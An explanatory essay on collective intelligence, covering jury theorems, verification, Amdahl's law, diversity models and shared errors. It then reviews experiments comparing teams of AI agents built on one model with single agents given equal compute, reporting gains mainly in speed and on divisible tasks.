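The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest of the models in 1785. A group with an odd number of members, *n*, votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every member picks the correct answer with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if more than half of the members are, which has the probability

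P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if *p* is above one half, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three is right 65 per cent of the time, among 11 about 75 per cent and among 101 about 98 per cent. Members who are right only 51 per cent of the time need a group of about 10,000 to reach 98 per cent. When members are right less than half the time, larger groups are less accurate. If each member is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

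The members also have to be about equally good. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time is bound by a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the group is right only 79 per cent of the time. Without the expert, it would take about 40 such colleagues, voting independently, to match the expert's accuracy. A group that can identify its best member should therefore often let that member decide.

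Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but does not make their errors independent, because they have usually seen the same evidence and learned the same concepts and methods. If a convincing witness lies, most jurors will make the same mistake.

Suppose the evidence is sound in 80 per cent of cases and misleading in the rest. Members are right two-thirds of the time when it is sound and one-third when it is misleading, so each is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But the majority of 101 members is now right only 80 per cent of the time, not 98, because it is nearly always right on sound evidence and nearly always wrong on misleading evidence. Adding more members would not help, since a very large group of this kind is right about as often as its evidence is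 sound.

### Many attempts and a way to check them

A group can do far better than a majority vote if it only needs one member to succeed and can tell which one has. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed 99.4 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the same 100 members would almost never find the answer. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, at least one of a million attempts will succeed 63 per cent of the time.

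The formula assumes a *verifier*, a procedure that reliably tells right answers from wrong ones. Lean, a computer program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, is a very good verifier, but most tasks have a worse one. The verifier has to be more accurate when right answers are rarer. If 1 per cent of attempts at a problem are right, and the verifier accepts all of those but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong. Making more attempts does not change that proportion. If only one attempt in a million is right, a verifier that accepts one in a million wrong answers is just as poor.

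*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests how much a verifier might help a group. It tested 15 AI models on multiple-choice legal questions. The best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly and a majority vote of all 15 only 84.3 per cent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so a perfect verifier could have reached that score. The figure overstates what the group knew, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. To pick out the correct guesses, a verifier would have to know the law itself.

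In the formula, *p* must also be the chance of success on the problem at hand, not an average over many problems. A system that solves 5 per cent of a set of problems might have a 5 per cent chance on each one, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. But if it solves the same 5 per cent every time and never solves the rest, 100 attempts would solve no more problems than a single attempt.

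Working independently is not always best for a group, even with a checker. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compares two methods using simulations and experiments with people. In one, solvers worked separately and the group kept the best solution. In the other, they took turns, each improving on the previous solver's solution. Which method did better depended on the problem's complexity and the solvers' skill.

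### Dividing the work

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that they can do at the same time. If that part is a share *f* of the work, *n* equally fast workers finish the job faster than one worker by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

When 95 per cent of the work can be done in parallel, ten workers are 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 are 16.8 times as fast and 1,000 are 19.6 times as fast. No number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5 per cent takes the same time however many workers there are.

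Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to finish in perhaps one year what takes the expert collective ten. For a group to reach that speed by adding members alone, more than 90 per cent of the experts' ten years of work would have to be divisible still further. Faster members would also shorten the steps that must be done in order, but not the time spent waiting for a crop to grow or a patient to recover.

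Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, which is often unrealistic. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), the computer scientist John Gustafson described programs that ran more than 1,000 times faster on 1,024 processors, because he had enlarged the problems to suit the machine and most of the added work could be done in parallel. Similarly, a drug company with ten times as many chemists does not develop one drug ten times faster, but it can work on many more drugs. So a huge group of AI systems might do far more science than humanity does and still take years to answer any one hard question.

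Division of labour can also make each worker more productive. In Adam Smith's example from 1776, ten men who divided pin-making into separate operations produced 48,000 pins a day, whereas an untrained man working alone could not have made 20. Output per worker was more than 240 times as high. Part of the gain came from practice at a single operation. Copies of an AI system benefit less from such practice because they can all start with the same skills.

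### Members who get stuck in different places

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known mathematical case for variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They reported that a team picked at random from a diverse population of able problem solvers outperforms a team of the best individuals. They attribute this to the best performers tending to resemble each other.

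In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions with different values. A solver is a fixed rule that takes any starting point to a stopping point that is at least as good. When one solver gets stuck, the next continues from there, until nobody can improve the result. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four possible solutions:

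| Starting point | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

Solver 1 is the best on average. Starting from a, it reaches b and gets stuck. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and then solver 1 can finish at d. A million copies of solver 1 would all stay at b, because none of them can improve on it.

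The table shows that solvers 2 and 3 together outperform solver 1, the best individual solver, although Romaniega says that no group without solver 1 can do so here. The pair reaches at least c from every starting point, for an average of 13/16, but finds d only if it starts there.

The theorem says that, with enough random draws from the pool, some random group will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because solvers may then switch between them without improving. If ties are ruled out, the assumptions already guarantee that all the solvers together find the best solution and that no single solver always does.

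The groups in the theorem are also strange. Suppose there are six different solvers and unlimited copies of each. Fifty drawn at random will almost certainly contain all six, including the best. The best fifty from 10,000 draws will all be copies of the best solver, which count as one solver in the model. As Thompson says, it is unsurprising that the best solver plus five others beats the best solver alone.

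Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which the theorem does not cover. The solvers search for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a ring. Each has a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which it tries in order, moving whenever the new value is higher. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, a team of ten chosen at random did better than a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, which is known to improve many algorithms. Hong and Page had scored diversity by comparing the solvers' lists position by position. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than a typical random team.

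That objection is a good one against the score, but it doesn't refute the idea. The score treats the steps 10, 6, 17 and the steps 17, 10, 6 as completely different, although the numbers are the same. In the lists that Thompson printed, the ten best solvers use only ten different step lengths, while the ten random solvers use 19 of the possible 20. The random team was therefore more varied in a way that the score largely missed. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, a reply to Thompson, likewise defends the diversity explanation and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Another reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects most of the criticism but finds the discussion of randomness valuable.

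None of this shows how often variety beats ability in practice. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that variety may sometimes beat ability, but that the models are not reliable evidence of when. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* suggests a partial answer, which is that variety helps most when there are many possible methods of search and the problem is "rugged", meaning that many solutions look good until one tries something quite different. Smoother problems have fewer such solutions to get stuck on.

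### What shared errors cost

The example of the misleading evidence can be made general. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' results, so that ρ is 0 if their successes are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive the cost from the variance of the group's average score. For *n* independent members the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With correlation it becomes

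*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Independent members would have the same variance if there were only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

of them. At ρ = 0.2, 100 members are therefore worth 100/20.8, or about five, and a million members are also worth about five. The ceiling is 1/ρ. If each of the 100 is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 67 per cent of the time instead of 98.

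The formula is exact for the variance but only a guide to how accurate a majority vote will be. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) points out that, even with three voters, the correlation between pairs does not determine how often the majority is right. It also proves that, under one standard model of correlated voters, a majority of three gets steadily less accurate as ρ rises, until it is no better than one member. In the example with misleading evidence, ρ is only about 0.07, but that is enough to make 101 members worth only 12 independent ones and to limit the majority's accuracy to 80 per cent.

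Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the formula to older experiments in which groups of people pulled a rope, shouted or mapped a simulated crisis, and got values of ρ between 0.02 and 0.35. Their value for rope-pulling was 0.12, which means that eight people pull about as hard as four would if nobody eased off. Here ρ measures lost effort and poor timing, not shared mistakes, so these results are little evidence of how alike people's judgements are. AI models do share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine of them were equivalent to about two independent voters.

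### What communication costs

Members who cooperate also have to spend time keeping each other informed. A group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which comes to 45 for ten members, 4,950 for 100 and about 450 million for an expert collective of 30,000.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, used this arithmetic in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain what is now called Brooks's law, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". New programmers need training from people who are already busy, somebody has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. Brooks meant the law as an oversimplification, and it applies mainly to projects whose parts depend closely on each other.

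A group can become too big because communication takes time away from other work. If each member spends 1 per cent of working time communicating with every other member, a group of *n* does *n* × (1 − 0.01(*n* − 1)) members' worth of work. Output peaks at a group of about 50, which does the work of about 25. A group of 101 spends all its time communicating and produces nothing. Running all the members 10,000 times faster would not change the group size at which output peaks, because they would still spend the same share of their time on communication. That size would increase only if communication became faster relative to the rest of the work, as it might between systems that read much faster than they can solve problems.

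Organisations avoid most of the coordination work by limiting who talks to whom. A hierarchy connects 100 people with 99 links instead of 4,950, but messages have to travel further. In an organisation of 30,000 with five levels of managers, a message between two distant departments may pass along ten links. If each person who relays it keeps 95 per cent of what matters, only about 60 per cent arrives. A hierarchy also depends on somebody dividing the work so that distant departments rarely need to communicate.

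### Experiments on human groups

The most direct way to find out whether a group outperforms its members is to compare it with the best of the same number of people working alone. *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (Laughlin et al., 2006) made this comparison with 760 students, who had to work out a code in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9 by proposing sums in letters and seeing the answers. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, but pairs only matched the better of two individuals. Groups of five did no better than groups of three. The task suited groups because a member who had found part of the code could easily prove it to the others.

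Adding members to a group may make it perform worse if they can't prove which answer is right. *The more the merrier?* studied how people make decisions about strategic problems with many interacting parts, in groups whose members worked separately. It concludes that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose right answers are hard to demonstrate. Much of a superintelligence's reasoning and planning would involve such problems.

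Other research compares groups with each other. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. In the first study, with 40 groups of three, one general factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and it predicted how well the groups later played draughts against a computer.

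In the second study, with 152 groups, this factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the cleverest member's intelligence (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). The results seemed to show that a group's intelligence depends more on how its members work together than on how clever they are.

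Other researchers disagreed. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Turn-taking and the number of women, which the 2010 paper had also linked to better performance, made no reliable difference. Credé and Howardson reanalysed earlier data that year and thought the evidence for a general factor was weak. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied with *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), which pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for the factor, and again found that how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill did.

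The larger dataset makes it likely that a general factor exists, but researchers have not settled how much of it comes from individual ability. Either way, the factor would not show that groups become superhuman, because it only ranks small groups against each other, and a group can rank first without doing better than its own smartest member.

The best-known trial of a very large group is Kasparov's chess game against "the World" in 1999. Microsoft hosted it online, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had about a day per move. Four strong teenage players suggested moves for the World, participants analysed them on a public forum, and the World played the move with the most votes. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, proposed a new idea on the tenth move and increasingly collected and organised the forum's analysis. Kasparov won narrowly after 62 moves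 and four months, and later called it the greatest game in the history of chess.

The World played much better than the rating of its typical voter, or of any of the four advisers, would suggest. The gain plausibly came from dividing up the analysis, checking it in public and having one person bring it together. Voting alone is unlikely to explain it, since most voters were far weaker than the advisers. When Krush's recommendation for the 58th move did not appear in time, the voters chose a weaker move. But this was one game with no control, so nobody knows how well Krush would have played alone with a day for every move and a chess computer, which many participants used.

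### What identical copies can use

Identical copies of one AI model can still use repeated attempts and division of labour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so 1,000 copies given the same problem will usually produce many different attempts. Where a reliable verifier exists, they can keep one that works. A coordinator can also give each copy a different part of a job, such as one wall of a house to paint. Thompson's remark that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times over is true of the fixed rules in Hong and Page's model, but not of language models coordinated in this way.

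Romaniega similarly objects to the model's assumption that a million Einsteins could do no more than one, since a second Einstein could more realistically continue where the first left off or take half of the work. Copies might well help in this way, but the extra time and labor would not give them a method that Einstein would never have thought of.

Voting helps copies of one model less than it helps a group whose members err independently. It removes the random variation between the copies' answers and leaves the answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each wrong answer less than 20 per cent of the time, a vote among 1,000 copies will almost always be right. If it instead gives one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, the same vote will almost always be wrong. Keeping the copies from communicating does not help, because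 their shared training can still lead them to the same errors.

Giving copies different information can make them somewhat more independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one AI model in three ways, with different examples each time, to classify the speakers in recordings of city council meetings. A majority vote of the three was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any one alone. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each version's errors were unique to it, and the rest were shared with at least one other version. Groups whose members already think alike gain little from deliberating, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so copies that have read different documents have more reason to confer than copies that have read the same ones.

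Diversity in Hong and Page's sense requires members that get stuck in different places. Different instructions may provide some of this, and models with different training should provide more, but adding copies alone provides none. A group of copies therefore works best on tasks that divide easily or have answers that a machine can check. On other problems, such as choosing a strategy that will take ten years to prove right or wrong, a million copies may do little better than one copy that thinks for longer.

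## What controlled experiments with teams of AI agents have found

Several research groups have tested whether agents built on the same model achieve more together than a single agent using the same amount of computing. In the most detailed comparison, the team was slightly more accurate on average and about three times as fast. In other experiments, teams did much better than a single agent on work that splits up easily and much worse on work that has to be done in order.

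### How a team works

Most teams have a lead agent that divides up the job. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a team from the company General Reasoning that resembles a small firm. Its lead agent, called the CEO, receives the task, writes a plan and decides how many specialists to hire, up to a fixed limit. It gives each one a role, such as data engineer, with a written description and a set of tools. It can also hire and fire later. The specialists run on the same model as the CEO, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done since they started.

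The agents then work at the same time. They share a folder of files, an archive for plans and research notes, and a message board with a channel for each topic. An agent can follow a channel in full, see only short previews of the posts, or mute it. It can also write to a colleague directly, or read everything that colleague has done so far. A message appears only at the receiving agent's next step, so it never interrupts that agent. An agent that depends on someone else's work, such as a tester with no code to test yet, can wait for a message. The specialists report to the CEO, which combines the results and submits the answer. In one run, the lead engineer of a team writing a chess program reported to the CEO that 1,150 of 1,270 tests passed, and listed which colleague was working on each remaining group of failures.

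Teams can also work without a lead. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four designs. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the system merges their outputs. In a centralised team, all messages go through a lead agent. In a decentralised team, members message each other directly. A hybrid team combines a lead agent with direct messages between members.

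In ScaleMAS, a design from Meta and Harvard, agents coordinate through a shared store of short messages instead of through a lead agent or direct messages (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*). Each message records one finished piece of work and the earlier messages it built on. An agent can add a message, search for messages on a subject, or open one it already knows about. Searches rank messages partly by how often later messages cite them, much as a web search engine uses links. A search returns only a few results, so the amount an agent reads at one time stays the same however large the group becomes.

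### What a fair comparison needs

A team normally uses far more computing than one agent. On most benchmarks, Zarov and colleagues' teams with eight hires produced four to eight times as many output tokens (the words and parts of words that a model writes) as a single agent. Models often give better answers when they use more computing, so a team might outperform a single agent only for that reason.

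Teams built on very capable models score higher than single agents, but the scores that companies publish often don't show whether one agent with the team's budget would have gained as much. For example, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report that accompanies the model, Anthropic gave scores of 83.7 per cent for one agent and 86.6 per cent for a team on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. For the later Claude Mythos 5, a table compiled by R&amp;D World (2026) lists 88.0 per cent for one agent and 93.3 per cent for a team.

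A fair test also compares the team with a single agent given the same amount of computation and with a set of agents that never communicate. For the first comparison, Zarov and colleagues refused to accept the single agent's answer until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team, and told it to keep improving its work until then. For the second, they had eight agents attempt the whole task separately, then had another copy of the model read all eight attempts and choose one. If the team does no better than these eight, the gain comes from having many attempts and not from working together.

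The match is imperfect. Counting output tokens leaves out what the agents read, and team members read many of each other's messages. A single agent made to continue after it judges its work finished may also waste the extra tokens. About 90 per cent of the tokens in the model's training came from team runs, so it was trained much more on working in a team than on working alone. These flaws probably favour the team, so a small team advantage is less impressive.

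### Accuracy at equal compute

Zarov and colleagues trained a medium-sized model, Avalon-M1-Mini, on 147 kinds of task. They gave every agent in a team the same reward, based on what the team achieved before a deadline, and then compared teams of different sizes with the two controls. These are some of the scores, in per cent. The last row is the average over all 14 benchmarks on which they ran every version.

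| Benchmark | One agent | 2 hires | 4 hires | 8 hires | One agent, as many tokens as 8 hires | 8 separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (hard-to-find facts) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
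| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4 | 50.3 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks (software repairs) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2 | 56.7 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

On the olympiad proofs, using eight specialist agents raised the score from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent. In a control, a single agent that wrote as many tokens reached 38.8 per cent, so almost the whole gain came from extra thinking rather than teamwork.

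Other benchmarks gave a similar result. Zarov and colleagues calculate that extra thinking recovered about four fifths of the team's gain on the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent. Leaving out the benchmarks where the team lost favours the team, and over all 14, extra thinking recovered about nine tenths. The team's remaining lead over the equal-token agent averages 0.4 points, which is too small to mean anything. In a related experiment on DRACO-Internal, the standard error was about two points.

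The best setup differed by benchmark, which the averages don't show. On JobBench, the eight-hire team beat the equal-token agent by 4 points and the eight separate agents by nearly 12, probably because the work had to be divided and then put together. On BrowseComp-Internal, the separate agents did best. One of eight independent searches often finds the fact, and the selector can then pick it out. On HealthBench, the single agent that kept thinking was clearly ahead.

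The best sign that cooperation adds something beyond extra thinking comes from the smaller teams. With four hires, the model scored 45.2 per cent on the olympiad proofs, 6 points more than the single agent with the eight-hire budget. The four-hire team probably also wrote fewer tokens than the single agent. But picking the best team size after seeing the scores makes teams look better than they are, so Zarov and colleagues report eight hires as their main result.

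The eight-hire team did no better than a single agent at coding overall. It did worse on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and about the same on ProgramBench (31.2 against 30.6 per cent). Results on long-run tasks were mixed. In KellyBench, a betting task, the single agent lost about 4 per cent of its money and the eight-hire team lost 23 per cent. In YC-Bench, a business task, the eight-hire team finished with $1.44 million and the single agent with $1.25 million, but the two-hire and four-hire teams finished with less than the single agent. Zarov and colleagues did not run the equal-token agent on any of these three.

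Models also seem to have to learn teamwork. The researchers put two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same kind of organisation without training them for it. With eight hires, each did worse than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Across all 16, Nemotron's scores fell by an average of 2.7 points and Inkling's by 5.2. Avalon-M1-Mini did better with hires on 12 of the 16, by an average of 3.6 points. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the other two models may have done worse only because they were unfamiliar with the tools.

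Avalon's way of organising work changed over the 200 steps of training. CEOs in software projects hired more lead engineers, whose share of hires rose from about 1 to 11 per cent. The leads did most of the building, while the others tested and reviewed. The share of teams in which one member formally reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. The average score over 16 benchmarks and all team sizes, including the single agent, rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent.

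### Which tasks suit a team

Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, ran the broadest comparison. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the prompts, tools and total computation the same. They divided this fixed computing budget among a team's members, so each had less to work with than an agent on its own. Zarov and colleagues had instead raised the single agent's budget to match the team's.

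The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a centralised team scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent in relative terms, which would turn a score of 30 per cent into about 54. In web browsing, a decentralised team scored 9.2 per cent higher. But in a planning task based on the game Minecraft, all four team designs did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent.

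The Decoder, a technology news site, attributes the contrast to how well the work can be divided. In the financial task, one agent could study sales trends while others looked at costs and market data, and the team could merge the results at the end. In Minecraft, every object a player crafts uses up materials and changes what the player can make next, so an agent planning step five needs to know exactly what happened in steps one to four. Splitting such a plan saves little time, and the agents have to use part of a limited budget to tell each other what has changed.

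Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. By their measure, teams of independent agents multiplied the errors in their working 17.2 times, because nobody checked for mistakes before they reached the final output. A lead agent that checked the work reduced this to 4.4 times.

Kim and colleagues found that a team rarely helps when a single agent already solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The benefits shrink as the single agent improves, while the overhead of coordinating remains. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they report that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94 per cent of further tests on two software benchmarks. They call it a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law.

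The Avalon results fit the rule only loosely. Compared with the equal-token agent, the eight-hire team scored 1.3 points higher on average where an ordinary single agent scored below 45 per cent, and 0.2 points lower where the single agent scored above that. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all their data is also better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It correctly predicted the best design for 87 per cent of the combinations they had held back, but explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

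If the rule does hold for more capable models, the collective route to superintelligence looks less promising. The members of such a collective would be good at most tasks on their own, and teams have helped least on tasks that a single agent already does well. However, a model's success rate depends on how hard the tasks are. A model that solves 90 per cent of today's tasks might solve 10 per cent of harder ones, and a team might help it with those.

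Programming is a useful case because software projects seem easy to divide. *CooperBench* (2026) gave cooperating agents the same total workload as a single agent and found that they did much worse, a result it calls a "curse of coordination". Stanford HAI's article about the work, *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), says that two models performed worse together than one alone. In ScaleMAS, however, four agents repairing software scored 80.0 per cent when they read each other's messages and 68.0 per cent when they worked separately. Nobody assigned them different parts of the repair, so they could share discoveries without having to combine separately written code.

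### How gains change with team size

Avalon's average score rose from 52.2 to 56.7 per cent with two hired specialists, but hardly changed with four (57.2) or eight (56.3). Scores on EdgeBench, a set of open-ended research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, also peaked at four hires. The single agent scored 0.185, and teams with two, four and eight hires scored 0.192, 0.198 and 0.181. Scores rose with every increase in team size only on JobBench, DRACO-Internal and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

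Part of the explanation is the time agents spend on coordination. In Avalon's long training tasks, the share of working time spent this way rose from 12 per cent with one specialist to 30 per cent with eight. If every agent had talked to every other, the share would have grown in proportion to the number of colleagues and reached 96 per cent. The agents avoided this by communicating more like a hierarchy. Teams that coordinated very little or a lot scored below average. The best share was 5 to 15 per cent for small teams and 15 to 20 per cent for large ones.

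The amount of code also grew more slowly than the team. Zarov and colleagues estimate that the number of lines rose with the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so a team with eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as a team with one. The exponent was 0.66 for open-ended goals, where eight specialists wrote nearly four times as much as one, and 0.31 for fixed specifications, where they wrote less than twice as much. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and the exponents may understate the growth because the head count leaves out the CEO, who also contributes to the output. Still, the difference between the two kinds of task suggests that large teams need a problem with room for many approaches.

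Bertalanič and Fortuna studied a different kind of group, in which every agent answers the same question and the majority decides. Their scaling law lets ρ, the correlation between members that limits what such a group is worth, change with team size:

ρ = *c* × *N*^(−β),

where *N* is the number of agents, *c* sets the overall level and β is how fast the correlation falls as the group grows. The number of independent agents that the group is worth is then

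*N* / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*^(−β)).

If β is 0, the correlation never falls, and the group is never worth more than 1/*c* agents. If β is between 0 and 1, the group's worth keeps growing, but more and more slowly. It grows in proportion to the number of members only if β is 1 or more.

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to groups of up to 30 agents, mostly small open models. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading the others' answers. On hard multiple-choice exam questions, *c* was 0.85 and β about 0, which gives a ceiling of about 1.2 agents. Thirty debating agents produced no more variety in their answers than one, and their first answers already agreed almost completely.

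On arithmetic problems with open answers, debate caused much of the loss. The correlation between agents rose from 0.51 before debate to 0.78 after, and 30 agents were worth about 1.8. When each agent instead reread only its own earlier answer, 30 agents were worth about 6, with β at about 0.25. At that value, a large group needs about 16 times as many members to double its worth. This growth was only in the variety of answers. When the researchers measured whether agents were right or wrong together, they found a hard ceiling on the group's worth in every version of the arithmetic test.

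The experiments also included a placebo, in which agents read answers to unrelated questions. On the arithmetic problems, this worked about as well as rereading one's own answer. A second look raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and reading other agents' answers changed it by at most 3 more. So most of the gain people attribute to debate between copies comes from thinking again, much as in the Avalon comparison. Of the changes tested, only mixing models from different developers raised the ceiling. These groups could not divide the work, so the law does not apply directly to a team whose members do different jobs.

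ScaleMAS provides the best evidence that adding agents can keep improving results. With a small model, going from one agent to 16 raised the score from 38.1 to 65.3 per cent on a web-research benchmark and from 24.0 to 56.0 per cent on mathematical proofs verified by the Lean checker. The proof score levelled off below 60 per cent after about 16 agents. In a third task, agents looked for 20 contradictions that the researchers had hidden in a large body of software documentation. One agent found 4.1 per cent of them, 16 found 29.4 per cent and 128 found 50.9 per cent.

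Qi and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from communication. When they let each of four agents read only its own messages, the score on the web-research benchmark fell from 55.1 to 46.8 per cent. It fell to 38.0 per cent when they removed the message store. About half of the advantage over separate agents came from reading what others had found. As the group grew, correct answers also relied more often on what another agent had found. The submitting agent had never opened one of the key documents behind its answer in 9 per cent of cases with two agents and 24 per cent with eight.

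How agents share information matters. In a conventional debate, where every agent reads everything the others write, going from two agents to 16 increased the computing per question almost ninefold, but accuracy stayed between 28 and 32 per cent.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that 128 agents are better than one agent with 128 times the budget, because Qi and colleagues did not test such an agent. They also designed the contradiction task to reward combining information from many places. They did not penalise false reports, so a larger group can score higher partly by reporting more pairs of passages. Even on this favourable task, 128 agents found only 1.7 times as many contradictions as 16 agents did.

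In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 agents build the same web applications. The number of tokens used per agent was lowest at about eight agents, which they treat as the most efficient team size. But total token use rose with every increase in team size, so eight agents used more tokens than a single agent did on the same application. Tokens per agent fell mainly because each agent did less. The scaling test did not measure whether larger teams built better software.

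### Speed

The clearest advantage of Avalon's teams was speed. On 12 benchmarks, the eight-hire team took about a third as long to reach a similar score as a single agent given the same number of tokens. An olympiad problem took the team 48 minutes and the single agent 132. A hard software repair took the team 46 minutes and the single agent 187.

The eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long as the team, even though they also worked in parallel. Each had to do the whole task, while the team divided it among its members. The selector also had to wait for the slowest agent and then read all eight attempts.

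Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from the record of each run. They assumed that every agent reads 15,000 tokens and writes 50 tokens a second, then added the time its tools had taken. This excludes delays from busy servers, but it assumes there is enough hardware to run all nine agents at full speed.

Nine agents were only three times as fast because some steps had to wait for others. On most of the benchmarks, between 26 and 50 per cent of the team's tokens were in the longest chain of steps that each depended on the one before. By Amdahl's law, such a team can be at most about two to four times as fast as one agent that writes the same number of tokens.

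A team is also slow to start. In another experiment, a single agent and a team each had 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research a question before writing a report. The design follows an experiment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The team did worse than the single agent at 3 minutes, when it was still hiring and planning, but better at the longer limits. On EdgeBench, the two-hire and four-hire teams overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes. For medical questions that take under three minutes, hiring a team made the work three times slower than with an ordinary single agent.

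So a customer has a good reason to use a team if they want the best answer by the end of the afternoon, but if they can wait until tomorrow, one agent could give them nearly the same answer using about the same number of output tokens.

### Copies do not always cooperate

Training for teamwork made Avalon's agents more helpful. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 to nearly 60 per cent. That is still short of the perfect cooperation that people who expect a collective superintelligence often assume among copies of one system.

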